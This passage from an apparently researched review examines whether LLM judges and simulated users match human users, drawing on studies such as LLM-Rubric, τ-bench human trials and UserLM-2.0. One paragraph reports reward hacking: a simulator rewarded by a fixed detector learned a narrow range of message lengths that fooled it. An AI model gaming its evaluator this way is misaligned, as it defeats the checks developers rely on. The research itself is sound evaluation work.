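Hashemi's team picked 50 real Bing search queries about Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and had GPT-3.5 produce a conversation about each in five different ways, which gave 250 synthetic dialogues. Three raters from a pool of 24 professional annotators read each one. The team dropped the few cases where a rater said the text was not a conversation between a user and an assistant, which left 741 sets of ratings, or about 31 per rater.

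For the test, 13 of the 24 raters came back and played the user themselves. A website assigned them a random Azure topic and one of three assistants, and they rated the conversation afterwards.

| | Synthetic dialogues (fitting) | Human dialogues (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 dialogues, 741 sets of ratings | 223 dialogues, one rater each |
| Who wrote the user's turns | GPT-3.5 | The raters |
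| Raters | 24 professional annotators | 13 of the same people |
| Rater's role | Outsider reading a transcript | User who held the conversation |
| Topics | Azure queries | Azure queries from the same collection |
| Assistants | Five versions, all GPT-3.5 | Three of the five |
| Language | English | English |
| Judge and rubric | GPT-3.5, nine questions | The same |
| Mean satisfaction (1–4) | About 2.9 | About 2.8 |

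Little changed between the synthetic and human dialogues except the writing and the rater's role. The average rating was nearly the same, so the test doesn't measure how the evaluator performs when a larger share of conversations is bad. The users were also assigned topics, unlike customers with a problem of their own, and before they rated the conversation, the website showed them all the search results available to the assistant.

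The assistants changed more between the two sets than the table shows. For the three that appear in both, GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each synthetic conversation from a single prompt. With a live user, the assistant had to answer each turn before the user wrote the next one.

| | RMSE, synthetic | RMSE, human | Pearson, synthetic | Pearson, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every conversation | 0.82 | 0.82 | – | – |
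| Judge's expected satisfaction score | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.182 | 0.143 |
| The same, calibrated for each rater | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.396 | 0.422 | 0.401 | 0.350 |

LLM-Rubric's error rose by 7% and its correlation fell by 0.05. With only 223 human dialogues, that fall in correlation could easily be due to chance. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.46 around the human-dialogue correlation of 0.350, so the true value might be as high as on synthetic dialogues or not much more than half as high.

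More synthetic ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped. When Hashemi and colleagues fitted the network on random subsets of the ratings, a fifth of them (about 150) gave reasonable results on the human dialogues, and the results had nearly stopped improving by four fifths.

Most of the improvement came from the eight narrower questions. Asking the judge only about satisfaction and calibrating its answer for each rater barely beat the constant guess. The question about how many claims carry a citation mattered far more than the rest. Without it, the correlation on human dialogues fell from 0.350 to 0.075. The fitted network may therefore work poorly in other settings. For a billing assistant that never cites anything, for example, the answer to that question would be blank in every conversation.

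The raters' own scores also differed between synthetic and human dialogues. In the synthetic dialogues, they gave an average of 2.3 to the assistant that could not search for documents, and 3.1 and 3.0 to the two that could. When people played the user, the averages were 2.7, 2.9 and 2.7, in the same order. The gap between searching and not searching shrank from at least 0.7 points to between 0 and 0.25, too large a change to attribute to sampling error. A firm that relied on the synthetic dialogues would have greatly overestimated how much search helped its users, even if it knew exactly how people rated those dialogues. Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether LLM-Rubric's predictions could be used to choose between similar assistants.

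### Error and correlation don't fit together

LLM-Rubric's correlation of 0.35 with the ratings implies a much weaker evaluator than Hashemi and colleagues describe. Even the best straight-line adjustment of its scores would explain only 12% of the variance in the ratings, since 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that it explains about three quarters by comparing its error of 0.422 with the 0.82 that a constant guess gives, since 1 − (0.422 / 0.82)² ≈ 0.74.

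The two figures can't both describe the same set of predictions. If ratings have standard deviation s and the predictions have correlation r with them, then

RMSE ≥ s√(1 − r²),

because the right-hand side is the error that remains after the best straight-line adjustment. With s = 0.82 and r = 0.35, the error must be at least 0.77. An error of 0.422 would need a correlation of at least 0.86.

The value of s does not explain the discrepancy. The paper's means and standard deviations for the three assistants imply a spread of 0.79 for the human dialogues, which lowers the required correlation only to 0.85. The paper's description of the measures does not explain it either, since in that description both measures compare predictions with ratings over pairs of a text and a rater.

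The simpler evaluators satisfy the inequality. For example, the calibrated satisfaction question has a correlation of 0.211, so with s = 0.79 its error must be at least 0.78, and the paper reports 0.784. LLM-Rubric and all its variants with a part removed violate the inequality. Violations also occur on other questions. For the number of turns, LLM-Rubric has an error of 0.232 on human dialogues, but the spread of the ratings and the reported correlation require at least 0.46.

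Perhaps the correlation was an average of separate correlations for each rater, in which case knowing which raters are generous would reduce the error without raising the correlation. Something like this is common practice. Dou and colleagues, for instance, standardise each rater's scores before computing correlations, so that generous and strict raters count alike. But this explanation would fit LLM-Rubric's figures only if differences between the raters' personal averages made up at least two thirds of the total variance. A version with no rater-specific weights, which can't adjust for generous raters, should then have had an error of almost 0.8, but the paper reports 0.601.

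The code and data are public, so someone could settle the matter by recomputing both measures. Until then, the correlation is the safer figure. It is also closer to what others find for task-oriented dialogues. *ChatChecker* (2025) had GPT-4o rate whole dialogues without any fitting, and its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.683 on everyday chit-chat but only 0.22 to 0.27 on three sets of task-oriented dialogues. A correlation of 0.35 would be a good result on such dialogues, and 0.86 would be surprisingly high. If 0.35 is right, LLM-Rubric's true error on human dialogues is about 0.75 or more, only a little better than the constant guess.

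The comparison between synthetic and human dialogues is still valid if the researchers computed each measure the same way on both sets. LLM-Rubric performed only slightly worse on human dialogues than on synthetic ones, but it is unclear how well it performed on the synthetic ones.

### Users the evaluator has never met

Every rater in the test had already rated synthetic dialogues, so the network had weights for each of them. A firm's customers have no such history, so the network would have no weights for them. When Hashemi and colleagues removed the rater-specific weights, the error on human dialogues rose from 0.422 to 0.601 and the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.198. The judge's raw satisfaction score, with no fitting, had a correlation of 0.143, so most of LLM-Rubric's advantage in correlation depended on the rater-specific weights.

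This is the paper's closest approximation to a test on new users, and it may overstate how well the method works for them. The version without personal weights was still trained on data from the people it was tested on, who were all professional annotators with the same instructions. For users who have never given feedback, Hashemi's team suggests using the shared weights and adding information about the user's demographics or behaviour. They expect this to give reasonable predictions but did not test it.

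Any evaluator that knows nothing about the rater is also limited in how well it can predict her satisfaction. On the synthetic dialogues, when the researchers gave the network the other raters' answers to the narrower questions about the same dialogue, its predictions had a correlation of 0.362 with the remaining rater's satisfaction. With that rater's own answers and her personal weights, the correlation was 0.611. Much of what makes a conversation satisfying evidently varies from person to person.

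Hashemi and colleagues propose predicting how each member of a trusted panel would rate a conversation and averaging the results, so a firm may not need to predict individual customers' ratings. The average gives every conversation a stable score, but it represents the panel's opinion, and the firm still has to assume that its customers would agree on average. They also propose treating a customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down as one more answer for the network to predict. Customers can rate private conversations that nobody else is allowed to read, but the firm would then be collecting ratings from the target after all, and most customers never leave one.

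*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instead gives its evaluator the user's profile and the same user's conversations in other scenarios, but no ratings from the scenario it has to score. The benchmark checks the evaluator against satisfaction ratings of real users' conversations, then freezes it and uses it to score replies from new models. This avoids collecting new ratings for each model, but the replies can become less like those used to check the evaluator.

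Hashemi's team hopes that LLM-Rubric will work in new domains if the judge is broadly competent, the rubric is broadly worded and the training examples show a variety of scores. The team acknowledges that it tested only a "slightly" different distribution, on the same topics. It also checked whether the network's probabilities were accurate, for example whether conversations with a 30% predicted chance of a 4 got a 4 about 30% of the time. The probabilities were accurate to within 5 percentage points on average, but this check used only held-out synthetic dialogues. It also pooled all of them, so errors in opposite directions for two groups of users could have cancelled out.

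### Judges on professionally scripted dialogues

Developers often check their metrics mainly on synthetic data. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) wanted to know how well such metrics work on dialogue that people wrote. They work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, where they hired professional scriptwriters to create a dataset called UPHELD. The scriptwriters wrote both sides of several hundred conversations in which, for example, a customer cancels a subscription, a student chooses a major, or a chef guides a beginner through a recipe.

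At each point in a conversation, the researchers hid the writer's next line and had a language model write its own. Five annotators compared the two lines without knowing where either came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how similar the information in the lines was, and judged whether the lines sounded like the same speaker and whether the model's line was a reasonable reply. The dataset has about 30,000 such comparisons, all in English.

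The researchers scored the same pairs of lines with twelve automatic metrics. Four were LLM judges with different prompts. Others were simpler, such as ROUGE, which counts shared words, and embedding similarity, which turns each line into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. The researchers also fitted three statistical models that combined the metrics to predict the human ratings. They then applied these models, unchanged, to two other sets of conversations that annotators had rated in the same way. In LLM Arena, the reference line came from a chatbot that users had preferred. In Topical-Chat, two people chat about a given subject.

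The table shows the correlations with human ratings of whether two lines gave the same information.

| | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE (best version on LLM Arena) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Linear regression, fitted on UPHELD | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
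| Support vector machine, fitted on UPHELD | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Random forest, fitted on UPHELD | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

On the scripted dialogues, the judges did worse than plain embedding similarity. Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of conversations like these. The task favoured similarity measures, though, because the annotators were rating how closely one line resembled another, not how satisfied a customer was. The prompts also matter. One that scored only 0.23 asked the judge whether a line seemed natural and human, while the annotators were rating shared information. But a prompt with the annotators' own instructions scored 0.36, still below the best prompt's 0.40.

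Some of the weakness comes from the human ratings, since the annotators' average kappa was only 0.33. The judge using the five-point scale matched the annotators' score 63% of the time when all five agreed, and matched the most common score 34% of the time when at most two agreed.

UPHELD also has no synthetic counterpart, so it can't be used to test whether judges get worse when they move from synthetic dialogues to human ones. LLM Arena is the closest substitute, since chatbots wrote both of the lines being compared. The judge that scored from 1 to 5 did better there than on UPHELD, and the yes-or-no judge did worse.

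The fitted models are better evidence of how well an evaluator transfers to new data. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the best of the three on held-out UPHELD data and by far the worst on the other two sets. The reversal was even sharper for style, where its correlation fell from 0.61 on UPHELD to 0.04 on LLM Arena and 0.22 on Topical-Chat, while the support vector machine's rose from 0.49 to 0.54 and 0.55. The random forest had probably learned score thresholds specific to UPHELD.

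Choosing between these models by the usual procedure, testing them on held-out source data, would have meant picking the wrong one. Hashemi and colleagues chose the size of their network this way, using synthetic dialogues. That choice happened to hold up on human dialogues, where the topics and most other things stayed the same.

Subasic and colleagues call the transfer of the other two models exceptional. That praise is partly justified for style, where the support vector machine beat every individual metric on both new sets. For content, the linear regression only equalled the best individual metric on each set (0.50 for ROUGE on LLM Arena, 0.57 for the yes-or-no judge on Topical-Chat). Still, a firm without ratings could not have known which metric would be best, and with the regression it would not have had to choose one.

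### Doing without human ratings in training

In an older experiment, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015, *Learning from Real Users*) trained an evaluator on simulated conversations without using any raters, and it proved useful with people. Their spoken dialogue system helped callers find a restaurant in Cambridge. The simulated user drew a goal at random, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, so the program could check whether the system had met the goal and label thousands of conversations as successes or failures. A neural network learned to predict the label without seeing the goal. After training on 18,000 simulated conversations, it correctly labelled more than 93% of new ones.

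The researchers then used the network's output as the reward while the dialogue system learned from 500 conversations with paid users. A baseline system learned from rewards based on the users' assigned tasks. In new conversations, paid users gave the first system an average of 3.94 out of 5 and the baseline 3.77. They considered 89.5% of their conversations with the first system successful, against 84.9% with the baseline. Both differences are only about one and a half standard errors, which suggests that the network's rewards worked as well as the baseline's. The network's rewards also required fewer conversations, because the baseline had to discard those where the user's opinion contradicted the task check and needed about 850 to obtain 500 usable ones.

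The design removed much of the shift that affects an LLM judge. For each turn, the network received a code for what the user was doing (asking for a phone number, say), the system's current estimate of what the user wanted, the system's own action and the turn number, but not the user's words. A wordy, polite simulated caller and a curt real one therefore looked much alike if they wanted the same restaurant. The label was also a matter of fact rather than a rater's taste, since it recorded whether the system had supplied what the user asked for. However, Su and colleagues measured the network's accuracy only on simulated conversations. A system learned well from the network's predictions, which is indirect evidence that they were mostly right for real users too.

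Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, reverse the arrangement by pairing real conversations with synthetic ratings. They took about 130,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. For each assistant reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote what the user probably thought of it, including a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained smaller models, from Google's Gemma 3 family, to produce both the rating and the user's next message.

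Users rarely state their opinion. Gemini classed 85% of their reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and just over 1% as praise. A model trained on such logs should at least not rely on the warm thanks that simulated customers tend to give.

On held-out WildChat conversations, the largest trained model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.449 with Gemini's, compared with 0.423 for a model of the same size that was only prompted to act as a user. Naous and colleagues also used a better test than agreement with another model, comparing the models' ratings with those that users themselves gave the assistant in 909 conversations from Dou and colleagues. The trained models' ratings correlated better with the users' than the prompted models' did at all three sizes tested.

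This approach could suit the software firm whose privacy rules keep raters away from its transcripts, as long as the rules allow a model to read them. The firm could fit an evaluator to the way its real customers write instead of relying on simulated ones. But the ratings would be one model's guesses about what customers thought. If Gemini misreads the silence of a customer who has given up, the smaller model will learn the same error.

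## Studies that put people in the place of simulated users

An evaluator fitted on synthetic dialogues can learn only from what simulated users write. To find out how that differs from what people write, researchers run a test with people in place of its usual simulated user. They keep the agent, the tasks and the scoring rule fixed, so any difference in the results should come from the users.

### The same 165 tasks with people

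In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated users in τ-bench with people. τ-bench is a public benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. Each task gives the customer a written brief, such as returning an air purifier. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and a set of company policies. When the conversation ends, a program gives a score of 1 if the database is in the expected state and 0 if it isn't.

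A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States for the role, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, four of them specially trained to imitate users or other people. After each conversation, the human customer answered a survey about the agent, and language models answered the same questions about the same conversations.

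Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The similarity between the groups sets a realistic ceiling on how closely a simulator can be expected to resemble people.

The researchers combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and has six equally weighted parts. Four of them compare behaviour, using word lists and text patterns to count features of the customer's messages. If a feature has the value m for a simulator and h for people, its score is

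100 · 2 min(m, h) / (m + h).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The score for each behavioural part (D₁ to D₄) is the average of its features' scores.

The fifth part compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

e = Σ (n_b / N) · |agent's success rate with the simulator − its success rate with people|,

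where n_b of the N tasks are at level b. The sixth part uses a, the average absolute difference between a model's survey answers and people's, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The index is then

[D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − e) + 100(1 − a)] / 6.

| Part of the index | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length of messages, politeness, dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
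| Information | How much the customer gives away, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Outcomes | Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

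DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The specially trained models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The 97.4 for people's ratings looks too high. Neighbouring answers to a five-point question are 25 points apart after rescaling, so an average difference of 2.6 points would mean people gave identical answers about nine times out of ten. The figure may compare group averages instead of individual answers. Even without ratings, the gap in the index would be nearly the same, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 76.4 and people at 91.7.

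A good score on one part of the index is little evidence of a good score on the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced the agent's success rates almost as well as a new group of people did (e = 0.086, against 0.081), but its index was only 61.9 because its behavior differed so much from people's. A firm that checked only whether its assistant succeeded equally often with simulated and real customers could miss large differences in the text given to its evaluator.

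### Polite, forthcoming and easy to serve

In the air purifier task, the agent asks for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer has it. The human customer types only the name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives both in full sentences, adds that it doesn't remember the order number, and later thanks the agent for handling the return. GPT-4o finishes in three turns, while the human takes eight.

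The totals show the same pattern. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, and the human customer bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested carrying on with something else. But the word counts cover all messages, not just those after a mistake, so they don't measure how customers react to a particular error.

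Simulators can err in opposite directions. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, hedged in 3.0%.

The agent passed the task check in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, and lower with the four specially trained models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty in following a complicated brief.

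Other comparisons also found simulated users more polite than people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with an assistant, and 1,856 in which a GPT model played the user. Simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations and people in 4.7%. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% and people in 25%, while most people gave no feedback. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people. People had a wider range of tasks and assistants than the simulated users did, but Wang and colleagues found the same broad differences when they looked separately at people who had talked to GPT models.

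The evidence on length is less consistent. Wang's simulated users wrote 178 tokens (word fragments) per turn, against 37 for people. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which also put people into τ-bench's shop tasks, found that simulated users and people took similar numbers of turns and wrote similar numbers of words per turn. The simulated users' messages were still about twice as likely to include a polite phrase (39.2% against 19.9%) or a question (18.8% against 9.8%). Wordiness therefore seems to vary more with the model and the prompt than politeness does.

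### Higher ratings for the same conversations

Simulated users often supply the ratings as well as the messages. Zhou and colleagues had models and people rate the same conversations, so they could examine the ratings separately from behaviour. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people's ratings was about average.

Raters could answer no, partially or yes when asked whether the agent seemed human-like. GPT-5.1's answers were on average 1.11 steps higher than people's, or 55% of the scale. It also gave higher ratings than people did for overall quality, by 18% of the scale (about 0.7 points out of 5), and for willingness to use the agent again, by 0.83 points out of 5. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

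The raters' different roles may explain some of this. GPT-5.1 judged conversations it had not taken part in, while the people had just been trying to complete a task. The website also showed them some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use. Some participants said this made the agent seem long-winded, which could have lowered the human-likeness scores they gave.

In Wang and colleagues' study, human outsiders also rated the simulated conversations, which helps to separate the simulated users' generosity from other causes. Simulated users rated the practical usefulness of the advice at 1.997 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Outsiders gave the same conversations 1.82, and human users gave their own conversations 1.57. So about 0.18 of the total difference of 0.43 comes from simulated users rating more generously than human readers. The other 0.25 could come from differences between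 the conversations or from the difference between reading a conversation and having it.

Dou and colleagues gave their simulated users a profile of a real user's background and writing style, and the best simulators' ratings then had a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with human ratings in both mathematics tutoring and document writing. This is compatible with Zhou's result, because a rater that is equally generous to every conversation can still rank them well.

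### The task check and people's opinions

An evaluator could also learn from τ-bench's automatic check, which involves no rater. But people considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures treat partial successes alike, people were about as likely to call a conversation successful when it failed (71%) as when it passed (67%). The check's results were only weakly associated with people's judgments of success (Cramér's V = 0.168, on a scale from 0 to 1). People's ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were also nearly the same whether a conversation had passed or failed.

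One reason is that some customers ask for things that company policy forbids. The agent passes the check by refusing, and the customer reports that a policy prevented the task from being completed. The agent passed in 81% of the conversations that customers described this way. Conversely, a customer who can't see the database may leave happy even though the agent changed the wrong order. The check can also fail an acceptable solution that its designers didn't foresee. If a firm fits an evaluator to such a check, the evaluator will predict whether the assistant followed the procedure. Those predictions are useful, but they reveal very little about whether customers were satisfied.

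### What an evaluator would learn from such data

Zhou and colleagues did not train an evaluator, so the effect on one can only be inferred. Suppose the software firm with the double-charged customer trains its evaluator on 1,000 synthetic dialogues. If its simulated customers were as easy to serve as the easiest in the study, the assistant would fail the task check in about 220 dialogues, compared with about 360 if people had played the customers.

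The evaluator would also see few customers who write three words at a time, send the wrong invoice number or flatly reject an answer. It would have little basis for judging how well an assistant draws out missing information, because simulated customers provide it unasked. The failures it did see might have different causes from failures with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of those with people. With people, the cause was more often a misunderstanding or an instruction that the customer had followed only in part.

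An evaluator trained on simulated customers' thanks might take a real customer's silence as a sign of failure. Or, if simulated customers say thank you even after bad service, it might learn to ignore tone and miss the one blunt "No" that shows something went wrong.

Messages of three words or fewer make up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's. Importance weighting would therefore give each of these GPT-4o messages a weight of 29, so the result would depend on a few examples.

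Reweighting can't correct generous ratings, because the model and customers would score the same text differently. If GPT-5.1 supplied the ratings, an evaluator would learn to rate a conversation's overall quality at about 3.7 when customers rate it 3. Subtracting the same amount from every answer wouldn't work either, since GPT-5.1 overrated human-likeness by half the scale and slightly underrated task success. Having people rate the synthetic dialogues, as Hashemi and colleagues did for LLM-Rubric, avoids this problem but doesn't supply the missing cases.

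### Whom the participants represent

The human customers in these studies were mostly playing a role. Someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier has no refund at stake, so they may be more patient or less careful than a real customer. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants seemed to make too little effort. In a sample of 51 conversations labelled by one of the researchers, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 acceptable ones. Real customers aren't filtered this way, so the true gap between their behaviour and that of simulated users may be wider than measured.

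The participants lived in the United States, 89% had English as their main language, and the tasks covered only air travel and shopping. Earlier audits had found errors in τ-bench's tasks and in its check for task success. These errors could distort the success rates and the comparison with people's opinions, although they affect both human and simulated customers.

To see whether the gap depends on who the customer is, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 shop tasks that it had completed 50% of the time on average with a simulated user. With White Americans who speak Standard American English, it succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average. With Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, about 11 points below it. Among people aged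 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 46%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. Americans succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that the simulated user had failed five times out of five. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect, because a simulated user with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the tasks with a 0% success rate would therefore have had some successes in another five attempts with the same simulator. The comparison between groups of people does not have this problem, because they all worked from the same pool of tasks.

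### More faithful simulators

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it had mixed results for Zhou and colleagues. They told GPT-5-mini, playing the user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. Across 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of messages with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human users. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

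Training simulators on real conversations looks more promising. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model only prompted to play a user did not help, as people preferred the new assistant to the original just 51% of the time. When the simulator was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, they preferred the new assistant 58% of the time. This is indirect evidence that the fine-tuned simulator resembled real users in ways that mattered to them.

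Newer simulators also do better on τ-bench. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a training collection of 21.4 million interactions, including chats with AI, Reddit threads and film dialogue. Osim-8B, the resulting simulator, scores 80.4 on a five-part version of the User-Sim Index that leaves out ratings. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that score alongside 80.2 for its own simulator, 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.75 for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have scored 76.4 without ratings, so the best new simulators have closed about a quarter of the gap between it and people.

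MIMESIS also matched the agent's success rates with people more closely than any other simulator tested (e = 0.069, against 0.188 for GPT-5.5). However, Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the agent, yet they give the same human success rate, 63.6%, that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. They probably reused the older human conversations. If people would succeed more often with the newer agent, a simulator that reproduces the 63.6% rate is harder for the agent to help than real people are. Phan and colleagues also lacked the survey answers needed to test whether MIMESIS rates conversations as people do, so they have shown progress only in simulating behaviour so far.

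Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, to convey a brief while evading a detector of simulated users. They counted conversations as valid if they ended properly, passed basic quality checks, conveyed at least 80% of the brief and were classified as real by at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2% were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. The strictest detector, trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's output, still gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 9% of being real, compared with 96% for real ones.

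Gul and colleagues also report a clear case of an evaluator failing after the texts changed. When the reward for sounding natural came from a detector trained only once, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled that detector, and only 11% of its conversations fooled any of the three test detectors. The figure was 14% or 25% with an LLM judge supplying the reward, depending on the prompt, and 42% with no reward for naturalness. Only retraining the detector every 25 steps, on new simulated conversations and real ones, raised the figure further, to 72%.

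Even a perfect imitation of what users write would lack some of the information an evaluator needs. MIMESIS was trained partly on conversations whose users had also reported their private thoughts. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to look for uncooperative behaviour in 2,155 of these conversations. The most common kind, at 41% of cases, was a user judging the answer by a decisive requirement they never mentioned to the assistant.

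## Experiments on new topics and domains

Customers also raise subjects that an evaluator's developers didn't plan for. The software firm may have fitted its evaluator on billing complaints and now need it to score answers about tax. To measure how much accuracy an evaluator loses in a new domain, researchers fit or choose it in one domain and compare its scores with human ratings in another.

*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) distinguishes between "domain" as a text's origin, its topic and its genre, and mostly uses origin because datasets come labelled with it. But datasets of different origin often also differ in which systems wrote the answers and what the raters had to decide, so an evaluator may agree less with people on a new dataset for reasons other than its topic.

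### Twenty-three dialogue metrics on ten datasets

Before LLM judges, researchers scored chatbot replies with smaller programs called dialogue metrics. Most were trained without human ratings, often to tell the real next line of a conversation from a random one. Their developers checked them against human ratings on different datasets, so nobody could compare the results. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, ran 23 metrics on the same ten datasets.

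Eight different metrics each came first on at least one dataset. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of single replies for five metrics on six of the datasets. METEOR counts the words a reply shares with a human-written one, so it can't score datasets that have no human-written replies to compare against.

| | Topical-Chat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog (GRADE's ratings) | DailyDialog (HolisticEval's ratings) | DSTC6 (Twitter) | FED |
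|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| HolisticEval | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | – | 0.32 | – |

USR, GRADE and HolisticEval each came first on a dataset from their own developers. Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics do best on the data their developers first used to evaluate them. They suggest that the developers trained the metrics on similar conversations, designed them around features of that data, or tuned their settings to it. HolisticEval had a further advantage on its own dataset because raters judged only the coherence of replies, one of the qualities HolisticEval measures.

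ADEM, one of the few metrics fitted to human ratings, did badly on almost every dataset where Yeh and colleagues tested it. It was developed using conversations from Twitter and a technical support forum. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.12 on DSTC6, which also comes from Twitter, and between −0.09 and 0.07 on the other five datasets.

Topic can't explain all of this variation. Three of the ten datasets contain conversations from DailyDialog, a collection about everyday life, yet USR's correlation was 0.06 on one of them and about 0.64 on the other two. The dataset with the low correlation has replies from more advanced chatbots, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The other two have replies from simpler chatbots, and one also includes replies written by people. An evaluator could therefore lose as much accuracy when a firm upgrades its assistant as when the firm moves to a new topic.

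Averaging the scores of all the metrics gave a correlation of 0.47 on Topical-Chat, higher than any single metric. On GRADE's version of DailyDialog, the average reached only 0.15, while the best metric, DEB, reached 0.36. Averaging protects against choosing the worst metric for a new topic, but it doesn't help when most of the metrics fail on the same data.

### Training on several domains at once

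In *PoE* (Panel of Experts), Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) tried to build a metric that would work on new kinds of conversation. They took conversations from five collections: everyday life, emotional situations, personal interests, factual topics and Reddit. They produced good and bad replies, for example by paraphrasing the real reply or shuffling its words. They used DEB instead of paid raters to label each reply as appropriate or not, and discarded replies where DEB was less than 90% confident, which left 2 million training examples.

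PoE consists of one language model shared by all five domains and a small add-on network, or adapter, for each. It uses the matching adapter to score a familiar kind of conversation and averages the scores from all five adapters for an unfamiliar kind.

PoE's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.43 on five datasets from outside the training domains, compared with 0.37 for DEB, the metric that had labelled PoE's training data. The same kind of language model without adapters reached 0.40 when trained on the same data, so the adapters added only about 0.03. Variety in the training data helped some metrics far more than others. USR's correlation on the unseen datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.37 after retraining on all five training domains, while GRADE's rose only from 0.30 to 0.32.

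The average of 0.43 depends heavily on one dataset, HUMOD, where PoE reached 0.67. The average on the other four was 0.37. HUMOD's replies came from random sampling instead of a chatbot, which probably made the bad ones easy to recognise. All five datasets contain general conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether PoE would work for a specialist subject such as tax.

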